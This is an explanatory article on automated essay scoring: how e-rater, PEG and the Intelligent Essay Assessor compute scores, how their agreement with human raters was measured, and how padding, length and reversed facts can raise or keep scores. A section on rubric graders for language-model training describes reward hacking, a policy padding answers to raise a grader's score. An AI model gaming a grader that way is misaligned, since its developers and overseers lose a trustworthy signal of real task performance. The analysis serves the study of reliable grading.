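# Automated essay scoring: agreement with human raters, gaming, and the lesson for rubric graders used as training rewards

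## What automated essay scoring is and why testing agencies wanted it

Automated essay scoring is the use of software to mark essays, usually with one number for overall quality. Developers take essays that people have already marked, measure features of the text, such as average word length or the number of commas, and fit a formula that predicts the human marks from those features. The software then applies the formula to new essays. Ellis Page, an education researcher at the University of Connecticut, built the first such program in the mid-1960s. In 1999 the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation behind the GRE and TOEFL examinations, began using its own program, e-rater, on a major admission test. The practice has been controversial ever since. The programs' marks match those of trained people about as closely as two trained people match each other, but writers,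 and later a nonsense generator, have got high marks from them for text that no human reader would pass.

### How large examinations score essays by hand

An essay examination begins with a prompt, the question or statement to which everyone must respond. Human raters, also called readers, mark the responses using a scoring guide, or rubric, that describes what an essay must have to earn each score. Burstein, Leacock and Swartz (2001), in *Automated Evaluation of Essays and Short Answers*, described this practice at ETS, where they were developing e-rater. The usual scale runs from 1 for the least competent writers to 6 for the most competent. An essay that stays on topic, has a strong and well-organised argument, and varies its words and sentence structures should earn a 5 or 6.

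The number is a holistic score, meaning that raters give the whole essay one score instead of adding up separate marks for grammar, organisation and ideas. They are told to read quickly for a total impression, keeping in mind everything the scoring guide mentions, before they decide on the score.

Until 1999, two raters independently scored each essay on the writing section of the GMAT, the admission test for business schools, because one person's impression is an unreliable basis for an admission decision. If the two scores differed by no more than one point, the examiners computed the final score from both. If they differed by more, as with a 3 and a 5, a third reader resolved the disagreement.

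Good raters do things that are hard to write into a formula. Zhang (2013), in *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays*, an overview published by ETS, pointed out that they connect a text with what they already know. They can tell whether a claim is factually correct, judge whether an argument is coherent, and recognise irony.

### Cost and inconsistency

Multiple-choice questions, which machines could score from the late 1930s, gave testing agencies a cheap alternative to essays. For a long time agencies used them even to test writing. Until 1986, ETS offered no test that required second-language speakers to write, according to Blood's literature review, *Automated Essay Scoring*. Before then TOEFL, its English exam for non-native speakers, measured writing ability through multiple-choice questions on grammar and written expression. Many educators thought this a poor substitute,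 since choosing a correct sentence is a different skill from composing one.

University teachers faced the same trade-off on a smaller scale. As the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *Rewriting Rules of Grading Essays* (1998), Peter Foltz, a psychologist at New Mexico State University, had about 200 students in his classes and would have needed three or four weeks to grade their essay exams. He gave multiple-choice tests instead, though he thought students learned less from them. He later helped develop an essay-scoring program.

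Before anyone reads an essay, an agency must pay to recruit qualified raters, teach them the scoring guide and certify them. It must then monitor their work and retrain those who stray from the guide. According to Zhang, more than 655,000 people took the GRE, the general admission test for American graduate schools, in 2012, and each wrote two essays. Having two people read each of those 1.3 million essays would require more than 2.6 million readings, before any third readings. Human scoring also means higher fees and a longer wait for results for examinees.

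All this labour does not guarantee reliable marks. Some raters are consistently harsher than others, and some avoid the ends of the scale. A rater who likes one aspect of an essay may score the rest too highly, which researchers call the halo effect. The essays a rater has just marked can affect how they mark the next one, and a whole group's standards can drift over time. Agencies use several raters per essay largely because of these errors.

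Training makes raters more consistent, up to a point. A 1992 study by Shohamy and colleagues, which Blood reviewed, found that training did far more for raters' consistency than their professional background did. However, the best results required intensive, repeated sessions, which a company with thousands of raters in remote locations might not manage. In a 2002 study by Kondo-Brown, the three raters were all native speakers of Japanese who taught it at the same university, and their scores correlated highly. They still differed in how severely they judged particular aspects of the writing, and their biases were most common with the strongest and weakest candidates.

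Shi (2001) compared native and non-native English speakers who rated essays from a Chinese university. The two groups gave similar scores for different reasons. Native speakers attended more to content and language, while non-native speakers attended more to organisation and length. Raters can therefore agree on a score without agreeing on what they are judging. This is a problem for using agreement between raters as evidence that their scores measure writing skill, even when all the raters are human.

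An automated scorer addresses some of these complaints. It always gives the same essay the same score, costs little per essay once built, and returns results almost immediately. But it cannot correct a bias that the raters share, because its developers fit it to the raters' scores. Zhang listed this among the method's weaknesses, and added that researchers knew rather little about how raters think while scoring.

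### Page's "trins" and "proxes"

Page started Project Essay Grade, or PEG, in December 1964. The College Entrance Examination Board, an American testing body, gave him pilot money two months later, and the federal Office of Education gave him a much larger grant in 1966. One of his aims was to reduce teachers' workload so that they could assign more writing.

Page acknowledged that his program did not do what a teacher does. *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (Page, 1967) separates two goals: analysing an essay deeply and truly, and simulating human judgement without much concern for how people reach it. Page chose to begin with the second, and he coined two words to mark the difference. A "trin" is a variable of intrinsic interest to the human judge, such as how apt the choice of words is, which computers of the time could not usually measure. A "prox"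 is something a computer can measure to approximate a trin, such as the proportion of uncommon words, which the program found by checking each word against a list of common ones.

Testing specialists now distinguish between a construct, which is the quality a test's designers want to measure, and its proxies, which are measurable features that stand in for parts of it. In essay scoring, the construct is skill in writing. Page's terms make the same distinction, although a trin could be one narrow aspect of good writing, while the construct covers all of it.

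To build PEG, Page took 272 essays by American high-school students and had at least four teachers judge each one independently. He and his colleagues then guessed which features might correlate with the teachers' judgements and wrote routines to count them, ending up with thirty proxies. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards for an IBM computer. The team used multiple regression, a standard statistical procedure, to weight the proxies so that their total predicted the teachers' ratings as closely as possible.

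Of the thirty measures, the standard deviation of word length, which shows how much a writer mixed long words with short ones, correlated most closely with the ratings, at 0.53 on a scale where 1 is a perfect relationship. Average word length came next at 0.51. The number of commas correlated at 0.34 and the length of the essay at 0.32, while the presence of a title was nearly useless as a predictor. PEG's programs largely ignored word order, so an essay with its sentences shuffled would have kept most of its score, though Page did not report trying this.

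The results were good enough to surprise Page. He fitted the weights on half of a set of essays and had the program score the other 138, which four teachers had also judged. He then printed the correlation between each pair of the five judges, labelled A to E, and asked readers to guess which one was the computer. The correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.61, and Page wrote that, for practical purposes, nobody could tell the five apart.

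Page had defined a trin as a quality in the writing, but when he described the experiment he wrote that the teachers' "judgments of overall quality formed the trins". PEG's proxies therefore approximated the ratings, and the ratings approximated skill in writing. Regression can improve the first approximation, and a comparison with more ratings can test it, but neither can improve or test the second. Page more or less acknowledged this when he claimed that the program had apparently reached the goal already, *if* one accepted expert ratings of high-school essays as the goal.

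### From PEG to e-rater and its rivals

Punched cards were unworkable for an examination with hundreds of thousands of candidates. Computing was also expensive, and Page put most of the work aside for about two decades. He returned to it once students had begun to write on computers. By 1995 he was working with 1,314 essays from an examination that 33 American states used to license teachers, and he used 1,014 of them to tune the program (*Education Week*, 1995). He still used the terms trins and proxes, and told the paper that "the proxes do a good job, and we're getting closer".

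In the mid-1990s ETS developed a competing program, e-rater, which could analyse sentence structure as well as count words. In February 1999 it replaced one of the two human readers on the GMAT. The rule for settling disagreements stayed the same. If e-rater's score and the human score were within one point, both counted towards the final mark, and otherwise a second person read the essay. Burstein and colleagues put the volume at about 375,000 essays a year, fewer than 3% of which needed the extra reading, much the same as with two human readers. E-rater was therefore saving ETS roughly 375,000 human readings a year on this one test.

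Two commercial rivals appeared at about the same time. Foltz, with Thomas Landauer and other psychologists, built the Intelligent Essay Assessor, which the education company Pearson later sold. It starts from an essay's content rather than its style. It estimates how close the essay is in meaning to material of known quality by analysing which words tend to occur together in a large body of text, such as a course textbook. Vantage Learning, a software company, released IntelliMetric in 1998, and the GMAT's owners began using it in 2006. Page sold PEG in 2002 to Measurement Incorporated, an assessment company, which kept developing it.

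ETS brought e-rater to the GRE in 2008 in a smaller role, using it only to check human scores. According to Ezzo and Bridgeman's *Overview of Automated Scoring for the GRE General Test* (2014), one person scored each essay, and a second person read it if e-rater's score, rounded to a whole number, differed at all from the first person's. The reported mark came from human raters alone. ETS restricted e-rater in this way because its own evaluation had found that the program gave examinees from China much higher scores than human raters did, and averaging the two would have carried that bias into the results.

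The risk from a wrong machine score depends on how much weight the score carries, which has varied a good deal from test to test. On TOEFL, e-rater's score counted towards the result together with human ratings. It was the only score on ETS's online practice version of TOEFL and in Criterion, a service that schools and colleges used for teaching and assessment. Zhang defended machine-only scoring where little was at stake, but thought the technology was not yet mature enough to work alone for high-stakes decisions. She wanted more openness about how the programs reached their scores, broader evidence that the scores meant what users took them to mean, and a way to catch errors before results went out. ETS still uses e-rater on the GRE. Its current guide for test-takers, *Understanding Your GRE General Test Scores*, lists an e-rater score as part of the marking of every essay.

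### Rubric graders and rewards

Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, face a similar problem to the testing agencies, because they need marks for enormous numbers of answers and competent people are slow and expensive. One solution is a rubric grader, a language model that scores an answer against written criteria, much as a human rater scores an essay against a scoring guide. The score is often used as a reward in reinforcement learning, where the model in training, known as the policy, produces answers and each answer receives a reward, the number that training pushes the policy to increase. When a rubric grader supplies the reward, training makes the kinds of answer that the grader scores highly more likely. Reward hacking occurs when a policy gains reward without doing better at the intended task, for example by padding its answers with phrases that raise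 the grader's score. Essay scoring interests people in this field because it is an older, publicly documented case of an automatic grader that won acceptance by agreeing with human raters and then had to mark the work of people who wanted a high score and had some idea of how it worked. The two cases differ in ways that could weaken or strengthen the comparison. The e-rater of 1999 added up weighted text features, whereas a language model can respond to what an answer means. But an examinee sits a test a handful of times, while a policy may produce many thousands of scored answers in training.

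## How e-rater turns an essay into a score

E-rater is the best documented of the commercial scorers. ETS has published its features, how the software computes them and, for some versions, their weights. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) pointed out that IntelliMetric, by contrast, relies on hundreds of undisclosed features. Like Page's program, e-rater adds up weighted features of the text. ETS changed the choice of features and the way it set the weights between versions.

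### Version 1: letting regression choose the features

Around 1999, ETS's e-rater could extract 50 to 60 features of an essay's syntax, organisation and vocabulary, according to *Comparing the Validity of Automated and Human Essay Scoring* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2000). ETS included a feature only if it both helped to predict raters' scores and corresponded to something in the scoring guide.

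Scoring guides ask for varied sentence structure. As a proxy for this variety, e-rater used a parser (a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences) to count subordinate clauses, infinitive clauses and auxiliary verbs such as "would", "should" and "might".

To assess organisation, the software searched for a list of cue words that writers use to open a point ("first", "second"), develop one ("for example", "because") or sum up ("in conclusion"). It had rules for discarding false matches. Burstein and Chodorow, in *Automated Essay Scoring for Nonnative English Speakers*, gave the example of "The first time I went to Europe", where "first" describes a noun and does not introduce an argument. The software then used the cue words to divide the essay into arguments.

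The vocabulary features rested on the idea that good essays on a topic use similar words, and so do poor ones. The software gave each word in an essay a weight:

weight = (count of the word ÷ count of the essay's most frequent word) × log(number of training essays ÷ number of training essays containing the word)

The first part is large for words that the essay uses often. The second is large for words that few essays contain and zero for words that appear in every essay, such as "the". The software compared two texts by computing the cosine between their lists of weights. The cosine is 1 when the texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 when they share no words with nonzero weight. To score an essay's vocabulary, the software found the six training essays with the highest cosines and averaged their human scores, counting closer matches more.

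It also scored the vocabulary of each argument separately. To combine these scores, it added them up, added the number of arguments, and divided the total by the number of arguments plus one. Two arguments that each score 5 therefore give the essay a 4, while five such arguments give it a 5. Burstein and Chodorow acknowledged that the adjustment favoured essays with many arguments.

ETS then built a separate scoring model for every prompt. Each model was trained on 270 essays that at least two people had scored: five with a score of 0, fifteen with a 1, and fifty at each score from 2 to 6. Stepwise regression selected the features that best predicted the human scores, usually 8 to 12 of them, and set their weights to minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and human scores. To score a new essay, the software multiplied the value of each selected feature by its weight,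 added the results and rounded the total to a whole number from 0 to 6.

The selected features varied by prompt. In the 75 models that ETS was running when Burstein and Chodorow wrote, the most common features were the two vocabulary scores, the number of auxiliary verbs like "would", their share of all words, and the number of terms that develop an argument.

*Toward More Substantively Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring*, by Ben-Simon and Bennett, describes a weakness in this way of building a model. Regression selects the features that best predict the scores of one group of raters, and the result need not match any reasoned account of good writing. Many features also overlap, so small differences between two sets of essays can change which ones regression selects. Attali and Burstein wrote that a feature could raise the score on one prompt and lower it on another, even though raters used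 the same scoring guide for both. They called this a real threat to validity, the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of writing skill.

### Version 2: ten fixed features

For version 2, ETS replaced the long list with ten features and used the same ones for every prompt. Most of them came from Criterion, ETS's teaching service, which already marked errors and labelled the parts of students' essays.

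Four features are error rates for grammar, usage, mechanics (including spelling and punctuation) and style. To find grammatical errors, e-rater uses counts of how often each pair of neighbouring words or parts of speech occurs in a large collection of edited text. It marks a pair in an essay as a probable error if the pair is much rarer in edited text than expected. Style errors include repeating a word too often. For each category, e-rater adds one to the number of errors, divides by the number of words in the essay and takes the logarithm. The logarithm stops a few essays with very high error rates from dominating the scale.

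The organisation feature counts discourse elements. A program trained on essays annotated by people labels each sentence as introductory material, thesis, main point, supporting idea or conclusion. An unbroken run of sentences with the same label counts as one element. The feature compares the essay with the five-paragraph form that American schools teach. *Automated Essay Scoring With E-rater V.2.0* (Attali and Burstein, 2004), a conference paper on an earlier version of the system, defines a full set as eight elements: a thesis, three main points, a supporting idea for each, and a conclusion. A supporting idea counts only if it comes straight after a main point, and a fourth main point adds nothing to the count. The feature's value is how far the count falls short of eight.

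Development is the average length of those elements in words.

Two features describe word choice. One estimates the level of the essay's vocabulary using a published index of how common English words are, and the other is the average number of letters per word.

The last two features compare the essay's vocabulary with that of training essays at each score from 1 to 6, using version 1's word weights and cosines. One is the score level whose vocabulary is most similar to the essay's, and the other is how similar the essay's vocabulary is to that of the top-scoring essays.

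The ten features have different units, such as a count of elements or a number of letters, so the software first standardises each one by subtracting its average across the training essays and dividing by its standard deviation. It then takes a weighted average and rescales the result so that e-rater's scores have the same mean and spread as one human rater's. An ordinary regression would bunch the scores closer to the middle, and Attali and Burstein noted that bunched scores usually agree better with raters. They accepted the lower agreement because they thought a program serving as a second rater should spread its scores as widely as the human rater does.

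### Where the weights come from

ETS can set the weights by regression, as it did in version 1, but with a fixed list of features it can also choose some or all of the weights by judgement. The 2004 paper reports regression weights for ten sets of essays: seven school grades from Criterion, the two GMAT essay types, and TOEFL. Together the sets contain almost 18,000 essays on 64 prompts. The system then had twelve features, including two that ETS later dropped: the number of words in the essay and the ratio of different words to total words. The table gives the weights for all the features except the number of words, using the 2006 names.

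| Feature | Average share of total weight | Range across the ten sets |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation (number of discourse elements) | 26% | 21–35% |
| Development (average element length) | 14% | 7–18% |
| Style | 10% | 6–13% |
| Word length | 10% | 7–15% |
| Mechanics | 9% | 4–13% |
| Vocabulary level | 8% | 5–14% |
| Grammar | 6% | 2–9% |
| Different words ÷ total words | 5% | 0–9% |
| Most similar score level | 4% | 0–10% |
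| Similarity to top essays | 4% | 0–8% |
| Usage | 3% | 1–6% |

Organisation and development again had the largest weights in the 2006 version. The two features that depend on the prompt together had 15% of the weight on average. Even on the GMAT's argument task, where examinees must criticise a particular piece of flawed reasoning, the other eight features had more than 70%. Attali and Burstein also tested a model without the two prompt-dependent features, and it agreed with raters about as well as the full model did.

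The alternative is to ask people how much each feature should count. In a study for the US government's education statistics office, Bennett and Ben-Simon (2005) had ten writing experts suggest weights for e-rater's features. ETS also built a web application in which a user loads a few sample essays, sets the weights by hand and chooses how strict the scoring should be. GRE staff used it to build a scoring model for one of their essay tasks from five sample essays.

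Attali and Burstein found repeatedly that weights chosen without optimisation did about as well as the best weights from regression. In one test they applied a single set of weights to all ten examinations, and agreement with raters hardly changed. ETS could therefore adopt weights that teachers would find sensible with little loss of agreement. The finding also means that raters' scores do not determine the weights. If two formulas give organisation different weights but agree with raters equally well, ETS cannot use agreement to decide which better describes good writing.

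### How length enters without a name

The number of words in an essay predicts raters' scores very well, but scoring guides do not mention it, and Burstein and Chodorow wrote that ETS had made a priority of eliminating any direct measure of length from e-rater. Indirect measures remained, because a long essay has room for more auxiliary verbs and cue words than a short one. When ETS later analysed version 1's features, it found that some of them implicitly measured length.

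The 2004 system took the opposite approach and made word count a separate feature. Length was going to influence the score anyway, so Attali and Burstein used this feature to limit its weight and tried to remove its influence from the others. Giving word count 10% to 20% of the total weight produced most of the gain in agreement with raters. The version published in 2006 has no such feature, and Attali and Burstein wrote that they had taken great care to make the remaining measures relatively independent of length.

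Two of those measures, however, nearly add up to a word count when taken together:

number of discourse elements × average words per element = number of words in those elements

The averages in the 2004 paper allow a rough check. The typical essay was three elements short of the full eight, and its elements averaged 47.3 words. Five elements of that length come to about 237 words, compared with 264 in the average essay. The figures need not match exactly, because the product of two averages is not the average of the products, and because the count leaves out introductory material and any main point after the third.

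The regression weights also suggest that essay length affects e-rater's score. By itself, average element length correlated only weakly with raters' scores, at 0.08 to 0.25 across the ten sets of essays. Yet it received the second-largest weight in the table, well ahead of several features with much stronger correlations, probably because it adds information that the number of elements lacks. Together the two features recover most of the word count, which correlated with raters' scores at 0.71 to 0.83.

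Perelman, a former director of writing programmes who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did not accept that a longer paragraph is a better-developed one. He made this objection a central part of his case against automated scoring in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*. He cited a 2008 study by two ETS researchers, Attali and Powers, who by his account found the number of words so strongly linked to organisation and development that they could substitute it for both.

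The error rates also slightly favor longer essays. The software adds one to every error count, so an essay with no errors gets a rate of 1 in 200 if it is 200 words long and 1 in 400 if it is 400 words long. The longer essay therefore scores better on all four error features.

How much essay length affects the score depends on how the features are weighted. In *Construct Validity of e-rater in Scoring TOEFL Essays*, Attali (2007) gave the features equal weights. The scores stayed just as reliable, and their correlation with essay length fell significantly. ETS could therefore have reduced the influence of length by changing the weights.

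### Two essays through the same sum

A small example with invented numbers shows how the parts combine. It uses five features instead of ten and skips the logarithms.

Suppose a prompt asks whether a town should close its main street to cars. One student writes 150 words, with a thesis and two reasons, each backed by a relevant example, which makes five elements of 30 words each. Another student gives the same two reasons at greater length, repeats the first in longer words as if it were a third, supports it with a made-up statistic and adds a conclusion. This 520-word essay has all eight elements, at 65 words each, and twice the first essay's error rate.

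Each contribution in the table is the essay's distance from the average, divided by the standard deviation and multiplied by the weight. The sign is reversed for errors because fewer errors are better.

| Feature | Average (standard deviation) | Weight | Short essay: value and contribution | Padded essay: value and contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discourse elements | 5 (2) | 30% | 5: 0 | 8: +0.45 |
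| Words per element | 45 (20) | 20% | 30: −0.15 | 65: +0.20 |
| Errors per 100 words | 4 (2) | 20% | 2: +0.20 | 4: 0 |
| Letters per word | 4.5 (0.5) | 15% | 4.25: −0.075 | 5.0: +0.15 |
| Similarity to top essays | 0.12 (0.04) | 15% | 0.12: 0 | 0.14: +0.075 |
| **Total** | | | **−0.025** | **+0.875** |

Suppose the software converts the totals to the raters' scale by doubling them and adding 3.5. The short essay gets 3.45, which rounds to 3, and the padded one gets 5.25, which rounds to 5. The number of elements and their length account for 1.6 of the 1.8 points between them before rounding. The short essay's cleaner prose narrows the gap by only 0.4.

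The real e-rater has some protection against padding because its style feature counts excessive repetition. A student who filled the page with the same sentence would lose some points, but could avoid most of that penalty by rewording the sentence each time.

### Comparing meaning by the company words keep

Pearson's Intelligent Essay Assessor compares essays by meaning, using a method called latent semantic analysis. The software uses its record of which words occur together to give each word a position in a mathematical space, where words from similar passages lie close together. An essay's position combines those of its words. Two essays can therefore count as similar even if they use different words for the same thing, a similarity that e-rater's cosines cannot detect. But the method ignores word order. McGee, in *Taking a Spin on the Intelligent Essay Assessor*, tried the company's online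 demonstration in 2001. He reversed the order of the thirteen sentences in a sample essay on the circulation of the blood and got the same score. He then reversed the facts in an essay on the Great Depression, changing "expand opportunity" to "diminish opportunity" and making Roosevelt a radical instead of a moderate, and the essay still scored 5.

### What no feature measures

According to Powers and colleagues, the GRE's writing test was meant to measure whether examinees could express complex ideas clearly, examine claims and evidence, support their ideas with relevant reasons and examples, sustain a coherent discussion, and control standard written English. E-rater's error counts measure the last of these fairly directly, but it has only indirect signs of the others. *Evaluating the Construct-Coverage of the e-rater Scoring Engine AES* (Quinlan, Higgins and Wolff, 2009), an ETS review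 of the program, cited evidence that e-rater's features captured low-level aspects of quality, such as sentence complexity and vocabulary, and recommended developing measures of content and organisation.

ETS fitted the formula to scores from human raters, who could judge an essay's reasoning. The formula can predict those scores without measuring reasoning itself because students who reason well also tend to write more, make fewer mistakes and cover the expected points. This pattern depends on how students usually write, and the formula does not ensure that it holds.

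None of the features checks whether a statement is true. If the student with the made-up statistic had written that 9% of shoppers arrive on foot instead of 90%, the score would have been the same. The features check relevance only crudely. The vocabulary features can detect whether an essay uses words typical of its topic, but a supporting idea counts towards organisation because of its label and its place after a main point, whether or not it supports that point. No feature tests whether a conclusion follows from the reasons given. If the student with the short essay added "not" to the thesis, so that it opposed closing the street, but left in both reasons for closing it, the score would barely change.

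## How agreement with human raters was measured and what was reported

No feature of e-rater measures reasoning, so ETS needed another reason to count the software's scores alongside a human rater's. ETS and its competitors relied mainly on agreement. They had people and software score the same essays and reported how closely the scores matched. Researchers measure agreement with several statistics, and the same scores can look excellent by one and worthless by another.

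### Five statistics for the same ten essays

Suppose that a human rater and a machine each score ten essays on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Essay | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Machine | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Exact agreement is the share of essays on which the two scores are identical, here 70%. Adjacent agreement is the share on which they differ by at most one point, here 100%. Neither figure corrects for chance agreement. Raters give most essays a score near the middle of the scale, so a machine that gave every essay a 4 would come within one point of this rater on nine essays out of ten.

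Correlation, usually written r, measures how well the two sets of scores rise and fall together:

r = average of [(human score − human mean) × (machine score − machine mean)] ÷ (human standard deviation × machine standard deviation)

The human scores have a mean of 3.7 and a standard deviation of 0.9, and the machine's have a mean of 3.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6. The average product of the paired deviations from these means is 0.44, so r = 0.44 ÷ (0.9 × 0.6) = 0.81. Correlation is unaffected by a scorer's consistent harshness or generosity. If a machine gave every essay exactly one point more than the rater did, r would still be 1.

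Cohen's kappa corrects exact agreement for chance:

kappa = (exact agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two scorers would agree if each kept the same mix of scores but assigned them at random. The human gave 30% of the essays a 3, 40% a 4 and 20% a 5. The machine gave 30% a 3, 60% a 4 and 10% a 5. Chance agreement is therefore 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.35, and kappa is 0.35 ÷ 0.65 = 0.54.

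Kappa treats a 3 against a 4 as no better than a 1 against a 6. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) counts each disagreement by its square, so that a three-point miss costs nine times as much as a one-point miss:

QWK = 1 − (average squared difference between the two scores of the same essay) ÷ (average squared difference when every human score is paired with every machine score)

The machine was off by one point on three essays, so the average squared difference is 0.3. Over all 100 possible pairings the average is 1.18, so QWK = 1 − 0.3 ÷ 1.18 = 0.75.

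The next table compares this machine with one that always answers 4 and one that adds a point to each human score.

| Statistic | Machine | Always 4 | Human score plus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 70% | 40% | 0% |
| Adjacent agreement | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Correlation | 0.81 | undefined | 1.00 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.54 | 0 | −0.30 |
| QWK | 0.75 | 0 | 0.62 |

QWK is the only one of the five statistics that penalises both bad machines without rating the generous one as worse than useless, and it became the field's preferred statistic. It also depends on who sat the test. When writers differ widely in ability, random pairings of scores produce larger differences, so the same scoring errors give a higher QWK. A QWK of 0.75 may therefore not be equally good on two different examinations.

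### ETS's studies, 1999 to 2012

Early reports favoured adjacent agreement, the measure that gives the highest figures. Burstein and Chodorow tested e-rater on two prompts from the Test of Written English, an ETS examination taken mostly by non-native English speakers. They trained a model for each prompt on 255 essays and scored 1,138 others. E-rater's score was within a point of the raters' final score, an average of two or three readings, on 92.3% of those essays, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.69. On ETS's live examinations, e-rater came within a point of one human rater's score about 92% of the time, as did a second human rater.

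According to a footnote in their paper, giving every essay a 4, the most common score, would have produced about 84% agreement. E-rater therefore closed roughly half the gap between this baseline and perfect agreement. Human raters also closed about half the gap on the GMAT, where they agreed with each other on about 92% of essays against a baseline of 83%. Adjacent agreement can also be high when e-rater consistently scores a group differently from human raters. On one prompt, e-rater gave Spanish speakers 3.69 on average and the raters gave them 4.07, yet adjacent agreement for the group was 93.5%.

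The GRE study by Powers and colleagues also reported exact agreement, and on that measure e-rater clearly trailed the human raters. The researchers had essays on 40 prompts, and two people had already scored each essay. But they had only 101 to 149 essays per prompt, and ETS normally wanted at least 250 for training. They tried two ways to get around the shortage. In one, they pooled the essays and built a single general model for each of the GRE's two tasks, the "issue" essay, which asks for an opinion, and the "argument" essay, which asks for a critique of someone else's reasoning. In the other, they built a model for each prompt from all its essays but one, scored the essay left out, and repeated this until every essay had a score.

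| Pair of scorers | Exact agreement | Within one point |
|---|---|---|
| Two human raters | 68% | 99% |
| E-rater (general model) and a human rater | 48% | 94% |
| Chance | 17% | 44% |

The chance figures assume that both scorers use all six scores equally often. Of the 36 possible pairs of scores, 6 are identical and 10 are one point apart. Real raters favour the middle of the scale, so the true chance rates were higher, as Powers and colleagues noted.

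E-rater's scores clustered even more in the middle. When the researchers combined each person's scores on an issue essay and an argument essay, e-rater put 473 of the 899 people in one middle band, where the raters had put 283. The raters put 38 people in the top band and 43 in the bottom band, and e-rater put only 10 from each group in the same band as the raters did. Admissions offices care most about the ends of the scale, but so few people score there that an overall agreement rate reveals little about them.

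The two kinds of model correlated about equally well with the raters' combined scores, at 0.73 and 0.74, but their correlation with each other was 0.82, lower than one might expect.

By the time ETS prepared e-rater for live use on the GRE, it had written rules for deciding whether a model was good enough. Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the GRE*, applied them to more than 750,000 essays on 252 prompts, all written between September 2006 and September 2007. The numerical rules were these:

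- The correlation and the QWK between e-rater and a human rater should each be at least 0.70.
- Neither should be more than 0.10 below the figure for two human raters. Without this rule, a model could pass at 0.70 on a test where people reached 0.85.
- The average scores of e-rater and the raters should differ by no more than 0.15 of a standard deviation, or 0.10 within any group of examinees that ETS checked.

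ETS also compared the software's features with the scoring guide, looked at how the scores related to outside measures, and estimated how many reported scores would change. A model can meet the 0.70 correlation threshold while leaving about half of the variation in the raters' scores unexplained, because the square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one set of scores that the other accounts for, and the square of 0.70 is 0.49.

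Before building the models, the researchers removed unusual responses using e-rater's advisory flags, which mark essays that should go to a human rater. The flags caught 96% of the issue responses and 93% of the argument responses that raters had scored 0, so ETS built its models from more or less ordinary essays.

Across all prompts together, every type of model passed the correlation and QWK tests. On the issue task, e-rater's correlation with a human rater was on average 0.06 higher than the correlation between two human raters. E-rater did worse on the argument task. With the general model, which ETS preferred because it was easiest to run, agreement with human raters was below 0.70 on 13 of the 139 argument prompts and more than 0.10 below the agreement between two humans on 17. On 37 argument prompts, the model's average score was too far from the human average, compared with only 4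 of the 113 issue prompts.

*E-rater Performance on GRE Essay Variants* (Attali, Bridgeman and Trapani, 2010), a later ETS experiment with more focused questions, reported similar results. On issue essays, e-rater's scores correlated with a human rater's at 0.82, while two human raters' scores correlated at 0.77. E-rater had no such advantage on argument essays, the task that depends most on reasoning, where both correlations were 0.74.

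A program trained to imitate human raters can agree with them better than they agree with each other. Powers and colleagues cited an earlier case, a 1997 study by Petersen in which Page's program correlated with human raters at 0.72 on essays by prospective teachers, while the raters correlated with one another at 0.65. This can happen because each rater makes errors of their own. Suppose every rating is the consensus that a large panel would reach, plus a random personal error. If two raters correlate at 0.65, the consensus accounts for 65% of the variation in each one's scores, and a program that reproduced the consensus exactly would correlate with a single rater at √0.65, or about 0.81. A second rater would correlate less well because their scores contain another personal error, whereas a program fitted to hundreds of essays averages most such errors out. On this assumption, the program's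 0.72 was better than a second rater's 0.65 but below the possible 0.81.

### The Hewlett comparison of 2012

ETS had tested its own product. The first large comparison of competing products came in 2012, when the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, an American charity, paid for the Automated Student Assessment Prize. The prize consisted of a private trial of nine companies' scoring engines and an open contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. Both tested whether software could mark the written answers that American states wanted in their new school examinations.

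Mark Shermis, dean of education at the University of Akron, and Ben Hamner, a data scientist, reported on the private trial. Its entrants included ETS, Pearson and CTB/McGraw-Hill. The organisers had collected 22,029 answers to eight prompts from six states, and human raters had already marked them all. The entrants received 60% of the answers, with the human scores, to train their engines. The final comparison used 4,343 others, between 304 and 601 for each prompt.

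Some prompts asked for essays of several hundred words, and others for a single paragraph about a text. One prompt gave students an account of the plan to moor airships to the top of the Empire State Building and asked them to describe the obstacles the builders faced. The top mark was 3 on some prompts and far higher on others. Set 2 counts twice in the results because students received one score for ideas, organisation and style (2A) and another for grammar and spelling (2B).

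In April 2012 the University of Akron announced that software and human graders had achieved "virtually identical levels of accuracy". EdSurge's *Can Machines 'Read' and Grade Essays Like Us?* (2012) reported that the software graded just as well as humans. Getting Smart's *Better Tests, More Writing, Deeper Learning*, a blog post also from April 2012, quoted Shermis as saying that the software "did as well or better than the human graders".

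According to the same post, 140 contestants in the open contest competed for shares of $100,000 by seeking the highest possible agreement with expert graders. A second contest used answers of 22 to 58 words. *Comparative performance of Artificial Intelligence Engines in scoring state assessments* (Ohio Joint Education Oversight Committee, 2018) reports that an undergraduate at the University of New Orleans won it, ahead of a graduate student in Slovenia and an actuary in Singapore. The commercial vendors stayed out to protect their code. On these short answers, human raters still agreed with each other better than the software agreed with them.

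The table shows the main results of the private trial. The figures come from *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner* (Perelman, 2024), which extracted them from the study. The "official score", which the companies' engines had to predict, is the one the state recorded after combining its raters' marks.

| Essay set | Official score | Exact: two humans | Exact: median engine | QWK: two humans | QWK: median engine | QWK: best engine |
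|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sum of two ratings | 64% | 44% | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 2A | First rater's score | 76% | 68% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 2B | First rater's score | 73% | 66% | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
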